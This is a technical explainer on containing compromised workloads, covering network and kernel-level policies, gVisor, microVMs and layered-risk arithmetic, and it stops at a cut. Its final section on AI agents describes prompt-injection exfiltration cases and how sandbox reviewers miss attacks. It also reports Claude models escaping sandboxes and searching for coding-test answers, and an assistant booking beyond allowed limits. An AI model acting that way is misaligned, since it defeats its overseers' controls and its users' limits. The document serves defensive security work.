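The policy below uses Landlock's rules, with plain words in place of the constants a programmer would write. As in the network policy, the ports and file locations are invented.

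```
# Deny all of these unless a line below permits them
control: files, TCP, UDP, capabilities, namespaces
control: signals and local sockets outside the sandbox

/usr/lib           read files, list directories    # libraries
/etc/resolv.conf   read                            # name service's address
/srv/work          read, write, create, delete     # documents in progress
TCP bind           port 8080                       # accept files from A
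TCP connect        ports 8443 and 53               # B and the name service
UDP send           port 53                         # name lookups
UDP bind           port 0                          # any free source port
```

The converter would apply these rules after loading its settings and before accepting its first document. Without the last line, name lookups over UDP would fail, because the kernel has to assign a source port before it can send anything.

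The policy stops the intruder's first two steps. No line permits reading a password file elsewhere on the system or executing any file, so the kernel blocks both the read and the launch of a scanning program. The kernel also blocks a connection to D if the database listens on its usual port. If D listened on port 8443 instead, Landlock would allow the attempt and only the network policy would block it.

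The intruder still has access to everything the converter needs for its job, including other customers' documents in `/srv/work` and any passwords in the converter's memory. They can also run their own network-scanning code inside the converter, so they don't need a separate program for it.

A seccomp filter could complement these rules by limiting C to internet sockets and refusing calls that mount disks, load kernel modules or inspect other processes. Landlock protects particular files and ports, while the filter stops the intruder from reaching parts of the kernel that the converter never uses.

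### Policies that depend on earlier actions

All the rules so far treat each action separately, but whether an action is suspicious can depend on when it happens. For example, the converter might need to start helper programs when it launches, but not after it reads a customer's document.

In September 2026, Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, presented BPFence, a language and compiler for policies with a memory. The converter's rule would look like this, leaving out the lines that import definitions:

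```
let upload_read = happened(read("/srv/work/*"))

policy no_new_programs {
  apply to pid action deny
  forbid exec(_) when upload_read
}
```

The first line defines a condition that becomes true when the process reads a document and stays true. From then on, the policy blocks any attempt to start a program. "Apply to pid" means the policy tracks each process's history separately. A developer could get much the same effect by having the converter add a Landlock restriction at the right moment, but BPFence doesn't require changes to the converter.

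Galletta's main example is an intruder who reads a private key for SSH, connects to port 22 on another machine and then starts a program. Write K for reading the key, N for the connection and E for starting a program. The policy is

always not (once(once(K) and N) and E)

where "once" means "at some point up to now". The nesting requires the steps to happen in order, with the key first. The policy kills the process at the third step, by which time the connection attempt has already gone through.

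A policy can also set deadlines, such as requiring a program to close each file within five seconds of opening it. The monitor's verdict is "ok", "pending" while a deadline is still running, or "violated", which is permanent.

Before compiling a policy, BPFence checks whether the kernel can carry out the requested response. It sorts violations into three types:

| What causes the violation | Permitted responses |
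|---|---|
| An event at a security hook | Alert, deny or kill |
| An event at an observe-only hook | Alert |
| A missed deadline | Alert |

A policy with several parts takes the weakest type among them. If the company added the five-second rule to the converter's policy, the whole policy could only raise alerts, and the compiler would reject the instruction to deny. The company would have to write two separate policies. This is inconvenient but prevents an administrator from deploying a policy that is meant to block something but can't. Galletta classifies all kprobes as observe-only, which is stricter than Tetragon, where some functions can be overridden.

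The compiler produces one eBPF program for each hook, and the programs share a table in kernel memory that records what each process has done. Galletta proves that the monitor detects exactly the sequences that violate the policy, provided that every relevant event reaches it and, for deadlines, that another event occurs after the time runs out. The guarantee covers only the policy as written, so the monitor would also kill a legitimate deployment tool that reads an SSH key, connects to port 22 and starts a program.

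Galletta measured the cost on a laptop, where opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without BPFence.

| Policy | Added time per open |
|---|---|
| Any policy, for a process it doesn't cover | 61 ns |
| 1 rule that ignores the file's path | 71 ns |
| 1 rule that checks the path | 240 ns |
| 20 rules that check the path | 295 ns |
| 1 condition on earlier actions | 260 ns |
| 10 conditions on earlier actions | 432 ns |

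Most of the overhead comes from working out the file's path, which takes about 169 nanoseconds. An extra rule adds 3 nanoseconds, and an extra condition on earlier actions adds about 19. In a test with the web server nginx, throughput fell by 5.5%, from 155,798 requests per second to 147,223. The server delivered the same small file repeatedly and never triggered the policy, so software that opens many different files could slow down more. The paper cites overheads of about 10% for Tetragon and for Falco, a similar tool that only raises alerts, but those figures come from a different benchmark on a different machine.

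The evidence on attacks is more limited. Each of seven policies was tested against one program that reproduced an attack pattern and one that did something similar but legitimate. BPFence blocked or reported all seven attacks and none of the legitimate programs. Because Galletta designed each policy for the attack pattern it was tested on, the results show that the policies work as intended but don't measure how often they would raise false alarms in normal use.

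The guarantees also assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the policy. An obvious way to evade it is to split the steps between processes, so that one reads the document and another starts the program. BPFence passes a process's history on to its children, which blocks the simplest version of this, but two cooperating processes could still split the steps. The company could instead keep one history for the whole container. The converter's helper processes could then no longer start programs once any process in the container had read a document.

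### One kernel for every workload

All these mechanisms rely on the kernel to enforce policy correctly, so a flaw in a kernel that several containers share can undo all their policies at once.

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw made public on 29 April 2026, is a recent example. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that an unprivileged user could change four bytes at a time in the kernel's cached copy of any file they could read, and use this to gain full control of the machine. A policy that gave the intruder read-only access to a file would not have helped, because the flaw required only read access to change the cached copy. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that the flaw affected cloud systems and Kubernetes workloads.

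The Copy Fail flaw had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the kernel's developers committed a fix on 1 April, four weeks before the announcement, and a working exploit was public within 24 hours of the announcement. Hosts that hadn't installed the fix were then exposed to anyone who could run code on them, including an intruder in a single container.

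A strict policy can still keep an intruder away from the flawed code. One policy in Galletta's additional tests covers both Copy Fail and a second flaw, Fragnesia, in another part of the kernel. Both attacks set up an unusual kind of socket meant for cryptography and then run a program with special privileges. The converter needs neither, so a seccomp filter that permits only internet sockets would have blocked this route before anyone knew about the flaw. But the filter doesn't help with a flaw in a call the converter has to make, such as opening a file.

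### gVisor and small virtual machines

Another approach is to give the workload its own kernel. gVisor, an open-source sandbox that originated at Google, puts a program called the Sentry between the workload and the host's kernel. When C opens a file, the Sentry intercepts the system call and handles it in its own code, as a kernel would. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process and makes only a limited set of system calls to the host. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the sandbox as an extra defence against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs.

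An intruder in C would have to find a flaw in the Sentry, and then one in the host's kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can reach. The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, a language that rules out many of the memory errors common in kernels. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, so taking over one doesn't directly affect the others.

A virtual machine goes further because it has its own complete kernel. Small virtual machines, sometimes called microVMs, leave out most of the simulated hardware to start quickly and use less memory. An intruder who exploited a flaw like Copy Fail inside one would gain control of only that machine's kernel.

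| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles C's system calls | The host's kernel | The Sentry | The virtual machine's own kernel |
| What C's intruder must defeat to control the host | The host's kernel | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | Usually the virtual machine's kernel, then the hypervisor |
| Main cost | None added | Slower system calls, extra memory | Memory for a second kernel |

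gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that every system call has to pass through additional layers and that the Sentry takes up memory of its own. Programs that make many system calls suffer the most, while others may see no noticeable difference. The project considers virtual machines harder to pack densely onto a host.

Both approaches also make it harder to apply kernel-level policies from outside. If C runs under gVisor, Tetragon on the host receives the Sentry's requests instead of the converter's, so it can't easily identify which document the converter opened or which program it started. If C runs in a virtual machine, the company could run Tetragon on the inner kernel, but an intruder who compromised that kernel could switch Tetragon off. The network policy is less affected because C's packets still have to leave through the host.

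The company can use gVisor for only some of its five workloads. C is the best candidate, because it handles strangers' files and probably spends most of its time computing, with relatively few system calls. The database D makes far more system calls, so it would probably slow down noticeably.

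## Whether the two layers together contain a compromised workload

Suppose an attacker has taken control of the converter C by uploading a malformed file. The company's network policies permit only its seven connections and the necessary name lookups. The Landlock policy also limits C to a few folders and ports and prevents it from starting programs. The attacker can run any code inside C's process but hasn't yet broken out of it.

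### Ten actions by an intruder in the converter

| Intruder's action | Network policy | Kernel-level policy |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the database D on its usual port | Blocks | Blocks, because C's rules don't list the port |
| Connect to the application server A on port 8443 | Blocks | Allows, because Landlock doesn't check addresses |
| Read a credential file outside C's folders | No packet to check | Blocks |
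| Start a shell | No packet to check | Blocks |
| Send commands to the host's container software through a local socket | No packet to check | Blocks |
| Read passwords in the converter's own memory | No packet to check | No system call to check |
| Read or overwrite other customers' documents in `/srv/work` | No packet to check | Allows |
| Copy documents to the backup service B, or overwrite files in a shared folder there | Allows | Allows |
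| Return a malformed file to A | Allows | Allows |
| Hide data in name lookups | Allows | Allows |

Together, the layers stop the workload from making either forbidden connection, reading the credential file, starting a shell or using the local socket. Using the socket may be the most dangerous of these. Administrators sometimes expose the container software's control socket inside a container for convenience, and anyone who can send it commands can start a new container with full access to the host.

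Only the attempt to reach D meets two checks. In the other four cases, one layer covers a gap in the other, so the layers mostly divide the work rather than back each other up.

The other five actions are hard to distinguish from normal work, because the converter reads documents, writes new ones, copies them to B, replies to A and looks up names all day. Reading its own memory doesn't require a system call.

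C's data can leave the company through name lookups, a route that is easy to overlook, even though C may connect only to B and the name service. An intruder can register a domain and have C look up invented names such as `4f2a91.intruder.example`, where the first part encodes a few bytes of a stolen document. The cluster's name service usually forwards lookups of outside names to the internet, where they reach the intruder's own name server.

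More detailed rules would catch some of this. A DNS proxy could refuse names that C has no reason to look up, and a rule that checks individual requests could keep C out of other workloads' folders on B. But these rules can't distinguish a good converted file from a malicious one, because the two differ only in their contents.

### The argument for containment

The case that C's policies contain the intruder has four premises:

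1. **Mediation:** Everything C does that affects the outside passes an enforcement point.
2. **Integrity:** C cannot alter the enforcement points or their policies.
3. **Least privilege:** The policies allow only what C's job needs.
4. **Harmlessness:** What C's job needs is not enough to do serious harm.

If mediation and integrity hold, an intruder in C can do only what the policies allow. If least privilege also holds, the policies allow only what the job needs. If harmlessness holds as well, the intruder can't do serious harm.

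Mediation and integrity go back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported an expert panel's conclusions for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away, but the panel worried more about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. An intruder in C is in much the same position.

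The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that carries out these checks has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every attempt.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the mechanism's size were not limited, nobody could be sure that it met the other requirements. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson calls the mechanism "a device to provide containment of programs in execution", and C's policies have the same purpose.

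The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* says that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also simplifies investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. It is one of the paper's eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) still presented to security students in *Principles*. Another is default deny, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel.

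Harmlessness is different because no enforcement point can guarantee it. It depends on what the workload is for.

### Paths without a check

Mediation can fail because real systems have more paths than their designers list. Network policies don't cover local sockets or shared folders on a host. Landlock covers both but misses some other file operations.

Some checks also happen only once. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. They advise scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Network plug-ins reuse earlier results for established connections, and Landlock does not restrict files that are already open, so an intruder in C inherits those connections and files.

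A check can also start too late. Galletta's guarantees for BPFence assume that the monitor is in place before the process starts. When an administrator changes a policy, BPFence prepares the new monitor before removing the old one, so enforcement continues. A system that removed the old monitor first could leave a workload briefly unrestricted at every policy change.

Finally, programs on the same processor can affect one another's timing without making a system call. Galletta's threat model excludes these side channels, as practical designs often do.

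Most of these gaps have remedies. A seccomp filter that allows only the calls C needs would close many of the paths that Landlock doesn't cover, and would refuse calls added in later versions of the kernel. After tightening C's policy, the company can restart C to close its old files and connections. Timing channels would remain, but they are usually slow, and a second program must receive the data sent through them. It is therefore reasonable to assume mediation when an intruder is trying to reach D, but less so when the intruder is trying to leak a short key to another program on the same host.

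### Attacks on the kernel and the policy controller

Integrity is harder to defend. C's network and kernel-level policies both depend on a kernel that C shares with other containers, and a flaw like Copy Fail can give an intruder control of that kernel. Galletta cites an earlier flaw, Dirty Pipe, which attackers could exploit using only system calls that default container profiles allow.

Anderson's panel found the same weakness in Honeywell's GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction switched off. This broke the rule that the mechanism must check every attempt. Even if the operating system counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.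 Testers had also broken into it several times.

Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one machine runs only part of them, but even that part is far too large to meet Anderson's requirement.

An intruder who can change the policy may not need a flaw in the kernel. Kubernetes stores the network policies and accepts changes from anyone with sufficient credentials. An intruder who steals an administrator's credentials can delete C's policy, and the enforcement points will then let the traffic through. CISA recommends that organisations look for ways to manage policies centrally, because consistent rules are hard to maintain across many environments. This is sensible, but central management makes the controller a very valuable target.

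C's own policies offer some protection here. By default, Kubernetes puts a credential for its control interface, usually one with few rights, in a file inside each pod. C's Landlock rules block it from reading that file, and its network policy blocks it from connecting to the control interface. The company can also tell Kubernetes to leave the credential out, since C never uses it. A compromised deployment tool is more dangerous because it needs both the credential and the connection.

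Someone can also tamper with the software before it is installed. Anderson's panel feared that someone who worked on an operating system could plant a "trap door", a hidden way to suspend its controls. The panel wanted people with security clearances to write the security functions, in a secure environment and in as few modules as possible. A company that installs Linux and an open-source network plug-in can't control who wrote them, although outsiders can inspect the code.

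The best reply is to put more barriers between the intruder and the enforcement points, and to shrink the part that everyone has to trust. The panel considered a new operating system built around a small "security kernel", and a design that gave each user a separate virtual machine with its own operating system, much as a company might now run C in a small virtual machine. According to the study's second volume, separate virtual machines could restrict sharing too much for some applications. That hardly matters for C, because it receives its files over a network connection.

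Testing can't fully settle whether this is enough. The panel pointed out that a "tiger team" of hired attackers reveals a flaw if it breaks in, but leaves the system's security unknown if it fails. In 1972, the panel knew of no team that had failed.

### Policies that grow too wide

Least privilege can fail without an attack. Suppose an update makes the converter fetch fonts from a new internal service, and conversions start failing at night. The engineer on duty permits all outgoing connections from C, conversions work again, and nobody narrows the rule later.

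Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny because people notice wrongly refused access sooner than wrongly allowed access. But default deny can't protect the company from permissions that someone adds on purpose.

It is also unclear what a job "needs", because its needs change as it runs. The converter needs each document only while converting it, but its policy always grants access to everything in `/srv/work`. A fixed policy has to allow everything the job will ever need, which may be much more than it needs when an intruder arrives.

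CISA suggests defining and testing policies as part of deploying software. The converter's update would then have arrived with a permission for the font service. Emergency permissions could also expire automatically after a day or two, so someone would have to decide whether to keep them.

A second layer helps less than one might expect, because the same broken connection can lead the engineer to loosen both policies. If the engineer opens all of C's outgoing connections in the network policy, Landlock still limits C to ports 8443 and 53. But if the font service listens on port 443, Landlock also blocks that connection, and conversions won't work again until the engineer loosens both.

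The company could get closer to least privilege by changing the workload so that A starts a fresh converter for each document, gives it only that document, and deletes the converter afterwards. Sharma and colleagues describe something similar at Snowflake, where each job has its own network policy that expires when the job ends. Starting so many converters would take extra time and computing power.

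### Harm through permitted actions

Even if the narrowest possible policy is enforced perfectly, the intruder still controls C's job. In the original design, where one converter serves everyone, the intruder can read every document that passes through C and send it out through name lookups. They could also replace the bank account number on every invoice the company converts. This would require no forbidden connection or file access, and customers might pay a great deal of money to the wrong person before anyone noticed.

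C's policies don't solve the problem of letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. Lampson described this problem, and Saltzer and Schroeder call it "confinement". Even solving it wouldn't protect the invoices, because the harm comes from changing them.

Using a fresh converter for each document makes it much more plausible that a compromised one is harmless. The attacker controls only the converter handling their own file, so there are no other documents to steal or alter. This version of C also doesn't need to connect to B or look up names, because A can receive the converted file and arrange the backup. The main remaining danger is a malformed file that exploits a bug in A. The company can reduce this danger by having C produce a very simple format, such as plain images, that A can check with a small amount of code.

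This approach doesn't work for every workload. The backup service B needs copies of everything, so an intruder there can destroy all the backups without connecting to anything, and can also read them unless the other workloads encrypted their data first. D has the same problem with customer records. The containment argument is therefore strongest for workloads that handle a little data at a time, and weakest for those that store the data an intruder is most likely to want. CISA likewise says that microsegmentation adds to defence in depth and to the proper management of data and vulnerabilities, but doesn't replace them.

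### Whether two layers multiply protection

People often justify layered security by multiplying together each layer's probability of missing an attack. If the layers fail independently, the product is the probability that all of them miss it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this reasoning and argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

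Consider the intruder's attempt to reach D, the one action in the table that both layers block. The numbers here are invented. If each layer fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail with probability

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now add a 5% chance of a shared cause that defeats both layers, such as a flaw in the kernel. In the other 95% of cases, the layers fail independently as before. The probability that both fail becomes

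0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0595, or about 6%.

The shared cause accounts for more than four-fifths of this. A third layer that is exposed to the same cause would hardly help:

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The first column shows why layers are attractive. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a paper on layered safety methods for AI, uses the same 10% failure rate to argue that very high safety usually requires several layers. But in the second column, no number of layers brings the risk below 5%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) lists common-cause failures among the reasons safety at CERN's particle collider can't be reduced to a few independent limits.

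This calculation adds the shared cause to each layer's original 10%. If the 10% already included it, half of each layer's failures would come from the shared cause, and both layers would fail together about 5.3% of the time. Reliability engineers call the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a shared cause the beta factor, and *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) mentions the beta-factor model as a standard way to estimate shared failures. *Defense in Depth* (2019) instead multiplies the result for independent layers by a dependence factor, which would be 5.3 here. It concludes that when defences tend to fail together, adding defences is a worse substitute for improving them.

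Even without a shared kernel, there are good reasons to doubt that the two layers fail independently. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent failures would, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A recent replication with 48 versions written by AI coding agents also found substantial common failure. If one engineer or AI model writes both of C's policies, both could easily contain the same misunderstanding of what the converter needs.

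*Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that this kind of probabilistic reasoning is valid for security as well as for accidental failures. But because an intruder chooses where to attack, a 1% failure rate is better read as the chance that the intruder knows a way past both layers, which they can then use repeatedly. If it were instead an independent 1% chance on each attempt, an intruder who made 100 attempts would get through at least once about 63% of the time. The chance can also change quickly, because once a working exploit for a kernel flaw is public, the 5% rises towards 100% on every exposed host that hasn't installed the fix.

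The calculation suggests that reducing the shared cause of failure would help more than improving each layer separately. Halving each layer's own failure rate to 5% lowers the combined risk only from 6.0% to 5.2%. Giving C its own kernel would lower the risk to about 2% if it cut the chance of the shared cause from 5% to 1%.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege applies the same approach to people. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different programs, organisations or individuals can each hold a key. No single accident, deception or breach of trust can then open it. The company could require one person to approve C's network policy and another, with different credentials, to approve its kernel-level policy. Snowflake's two network checks lack this separation because both use a policy from the same central service, so a wrong address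 in that policy would pass both checks.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to the rest of the table. Only the kernel-level policy can stop the intruder from starting a shell, so with these numbers it would fail to do so 14.5% of the time. The intruder can always send documents to B, because both layers permit it. An intruder will usually choose the easiest route to what they want, so the 6% is a poor measure of C's overall safety.

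Real failure rates for the two layers together are hard to find. Bishop Fox's attackers faced only network segmentation, and Galletta's test programs faced only kernel-level policies. Snowflake comes closer to combining the layers, since it runs customers' code under gVisor and checks outgoing traffic, but Sharma and colleagues don't give a failure rate for either measure.

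## Which assumptions change when the workload is an AI agent

Suppose the company replaces the converter C with an AI agent. Customers now upload documents along with a request, such as "put these invoices into one spreadsheet". C handles each request in a loop:

1. C's software sends the request to a language model, along with any text C has read so far. The model usually runs on another company's servers, called a model service.
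2. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a short program it has just written.
3. C's software carries out the action inside C's container and adds the result to the text.
4. The loop continues until the model replies that the job is done.

Enforcement points work the same way for AI agents as for other workloads. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's account of securing its own agents, points out that agents still read files, open network connections and start processes, so existing tools can contain them. But policies for ordinary workloads rest on four assumptions that fit agents less well.

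| Assumption | Converter | AI agent | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can list the workload's needs in advance | Mostly true | True only for narrow tasks | A fixed boundary with reviewed exceptions |
| Those needs are stable | True between software updates | They change with each task | Permissions for one task or phase |
| The workload's identity shows its purpose | True until an intruder takes over | Identity doesn't show whose instructions the agent is following | Permissions that depend on whose content the agent is reading |
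| The workload doesn't look for other routes | True until an intruder takes over | Often false | Planning as though an intruder already controls the workload |

### Needs that nobody can list in advance

The converter's developers can list the folders and ports its code uses. The agent writes new code for each request, so they can't list in advance what it will use. One request may need a library for reading scanned pages, and another may need exchange rates from a website. The company also loses one of its most useful kernel-level rules, a ban on starting other programs, because the agent starts them constantly and the converter never had to.

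A fixed boundary can allow most of what a coding agent does, but nearly all the actions it stops may be acceptable. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex. By default, a sandbox lets Codex read files, edit those in one folder and run commands there, but blocks the network. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 (about 93%) stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed permission, and an automatic reviewer approved 713 of them.

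People who have to decide on the exceptions may stop paying attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts, and believes that users look less carefully as prompts pile up. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A clearer warning sign is Trębacz and colleagues' finding that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had permanently allowed every command that begins with `python`, which lets the agent run any Python program outside the sandbox.

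Letting an agent do more inside a firm boundary reduces the number of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox enforced by the operating system cut them by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

OpenAI's Auto-review sends the remaining requests to a separate AI model. In the snapshot, it refused seven requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. On constructed test cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent went beyond its task. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate was 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. A similar reviewer in Claude Code misses about 17% of overeager actions, though the tests differ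 too much to rank the two.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and that it doesn't review what an agent does inside the sandbox. Auto-review is a reasonable way to grant exceptions to the sandbox, but it can't replace it.

### Needs that change during a job

An agent may need internet access at the start of a job to install a library, and access to customers' documents later. A fixed policy has to permit both for the whole job, so the agent can read private documents while it is connected to the internet.

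The company could give each phase its own permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this arrangement for the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers. A setup phase can use the network to install software and can access any secrets the customer has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the customer enables internet access. C could likewise install a standard set of libraries and lose its internet access before it opens a document. If it later needed another library, it would have to stop or continue without it.

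The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also covers permissions that outlast their purpose. It is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one hypothetical scenario, an agent that sorts customer support tickets gets broad permissions at start-up, and an attacker later compromises a scheduling component it uses. The agent still relies on the original permission decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. Weak segmentation then lets the attacker move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

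The agencies recommend checking permission for every request and replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job ends. More of the system then depends on the decision point staying available.

### Identity and the confused deputy

A certificate can still prove that a connection came from C. For the converter, this also gives a good idea of what the connection is for. But an agent can use the same identity to serve a customer or, under prompt injection, to follow instructions that a stranger hid in a document.

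In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a nearly true case from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time:

1. The operating system let a compiler, a program that translates source code, write to any file in its own directory so that it could record statistics.
2. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
3. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file.
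4. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to that file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The check worked as its designers intended. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operating system, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

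Hardy preferred capabilities, in the sense of references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With these, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

Suppose an attacker uploads an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to include other customers' documents in the spreadsheet. C is allowed to read those documents and return spreadsheets. If it follows the instruction, the attacker receives other customers' data in an ordinary reply, and every action is on the allow-list. Unlike an attack on the old converter, this one doesn't need a bug in the code.

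The problem is harder to fix in an agent than in a compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks they may never prevent every attack.

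Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A company that accepts documents from strangers should expect attackers to make many attempts.

Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. If an agent has capabilities for two customers' folders, an instruction in one customer's document could still lead it to use its capability for the other customer's folder. The company therefore has to limit which capabilities C holds at once. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes content from some party has only that party's privileges. While C works on one customer's documents, it would have no access to anyone else's. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly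 recommends separate environments for users who must not share data.

The rule is hard to apply strictly when a customer uploads invoices from several suppliers, because C couldn't read one supplier's invoice while it had access to another's. As with the converter, the company could start a fresh agent for each invoice, have it return only the date and amount, and use ordinary code to fill in the spreadsheet. A malicious invoice could still produce a false amount, but it couldn't affect how C handles the others.

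Attackers can also pass instructions to an agent through its user. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. Since the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credential file out of the agent's reach, work in such cases.

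### Agents that look for other routes

When the converter tries a forbidden connection, it gets an error and the job fails. A gap elsewhere in its policy does no harm until an intruder finds it. But an agent may treat the same error as a problem to solve and try something else.

This persistence is often useful, as when Codex finds a safer way to continue after a refusal. But it can also lead an agent to exceed a limit that its user didn't think to mention. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the booking system was supposed to allow. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

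Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In its experience, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A policy that worked well with one model may therefore be inadequate for its successor.

Blocked attempts also become harder to interpret. If the converter tries to connect to database D, an intruder is the most likely explanation. If an agent tries to reach an unfamiliar site, it may just be looking for a library. David C nevertheless advises monitoring failed actions, because attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection before it works. At OpenAI, a separate AI agent investigates alerts about Codex alongside the user's request, the approval decisions and the results of earlier actions, then passes its analysis to the security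 team (OpenAI, 2026).

The safest replacement for the fourth assumption is that an intruder already controls C, and C's policy should be written accordingly. The company can no longer leave a local socket or an unused port open because C's software never uses it.

### Model services, code hosts and package stores

Agents often need outside services that offer far more functions than any one job uses. A rule that permits a service's host name permits all of that service's functions.

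The model service is the hardest destination to block, because the agent can't work without it. Anthropic describes a flaw that an outside party reported in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in a virtual machine. The network policy permitted connections to Anthropic's model service. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account with that service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the user's folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload, as its rules required.

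Anthropic now thinks of an allow-list entry as a "capability grant" that covers everything a destination can do. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that reads requests to the model service and accepts only those with the virtual machine's own temporary credential. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an intruder who gained full control of the machine might bypass it. Even a perfect rule would let the agent send documents to the model service, because the model has to read them.

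Code hosts pose a similar problem. GitHub serves public libraries, private projects and strangers' uploads from the same domain. If C may connect to `github.com`, it can download a library, but it could also use an attacker's credential to upload a customer's document. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the host name and doesn't decrypt traffic, according to Anthropic's documentation, so it can't tell the download from the upload.

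The cloud version of Claude Code narrows this access with a proxy for Git, the tool developers use to exchange code. The sandbox contains only a limited credential. The proxy checks that credential, the project and the branch (a line of work within the project), then adds the real GitHub credential and forwards the request. The limited credential resembles one of Hardy's capabilities because it is tied to a particular destination.

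Package stores supply the libraries that programs install. Installing a library often means running a stranger's code, and its documentation may contain a prompt injection. A company can run its own store of approved versions, but a store that fetches packages on demand needs an internet connection. This gives it wider access than the agents it serves, much like backup service B under the policy that let it connect back.

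### Two sandboxes with different access

Agent Sandbox is a project for running isolated workloads, including AI agents, on Kubernetes. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* gives two sandboxes different access to GitHub:

1. One sandbox has the label `team-a` and the other has the label `team-b`.
2. A first policy permits name lookups for both, which puts all their other egress under default deny.
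3. A second policy lets `team-a` connect to `github.com` on port 443. It can now copy a project from GitHub. The same command in `team-b` looks up the address successfully, but the connection times out.
4. A third policy gives `team-b` the same permission, and its copy succeeds too.

The example relies on Cilium's host-name rules. Cilium can also log each blocked attempt with the sandbox's name and the destination, so administrators can investigate or raise an alert.

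Each sandbox also has its own Kubernetes service account, a separate kind of identity, but Cilium uses the label to control network access. An administrator who changed or deleted the account, expecting to change the sandbox's network access, would have no effect on its connections.

The identity in this example represents a team rather than a task, and a sandbox that is allowed to connect to GitHub is allowed to use any project there.

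### Operating-system sandboxes for coding agents

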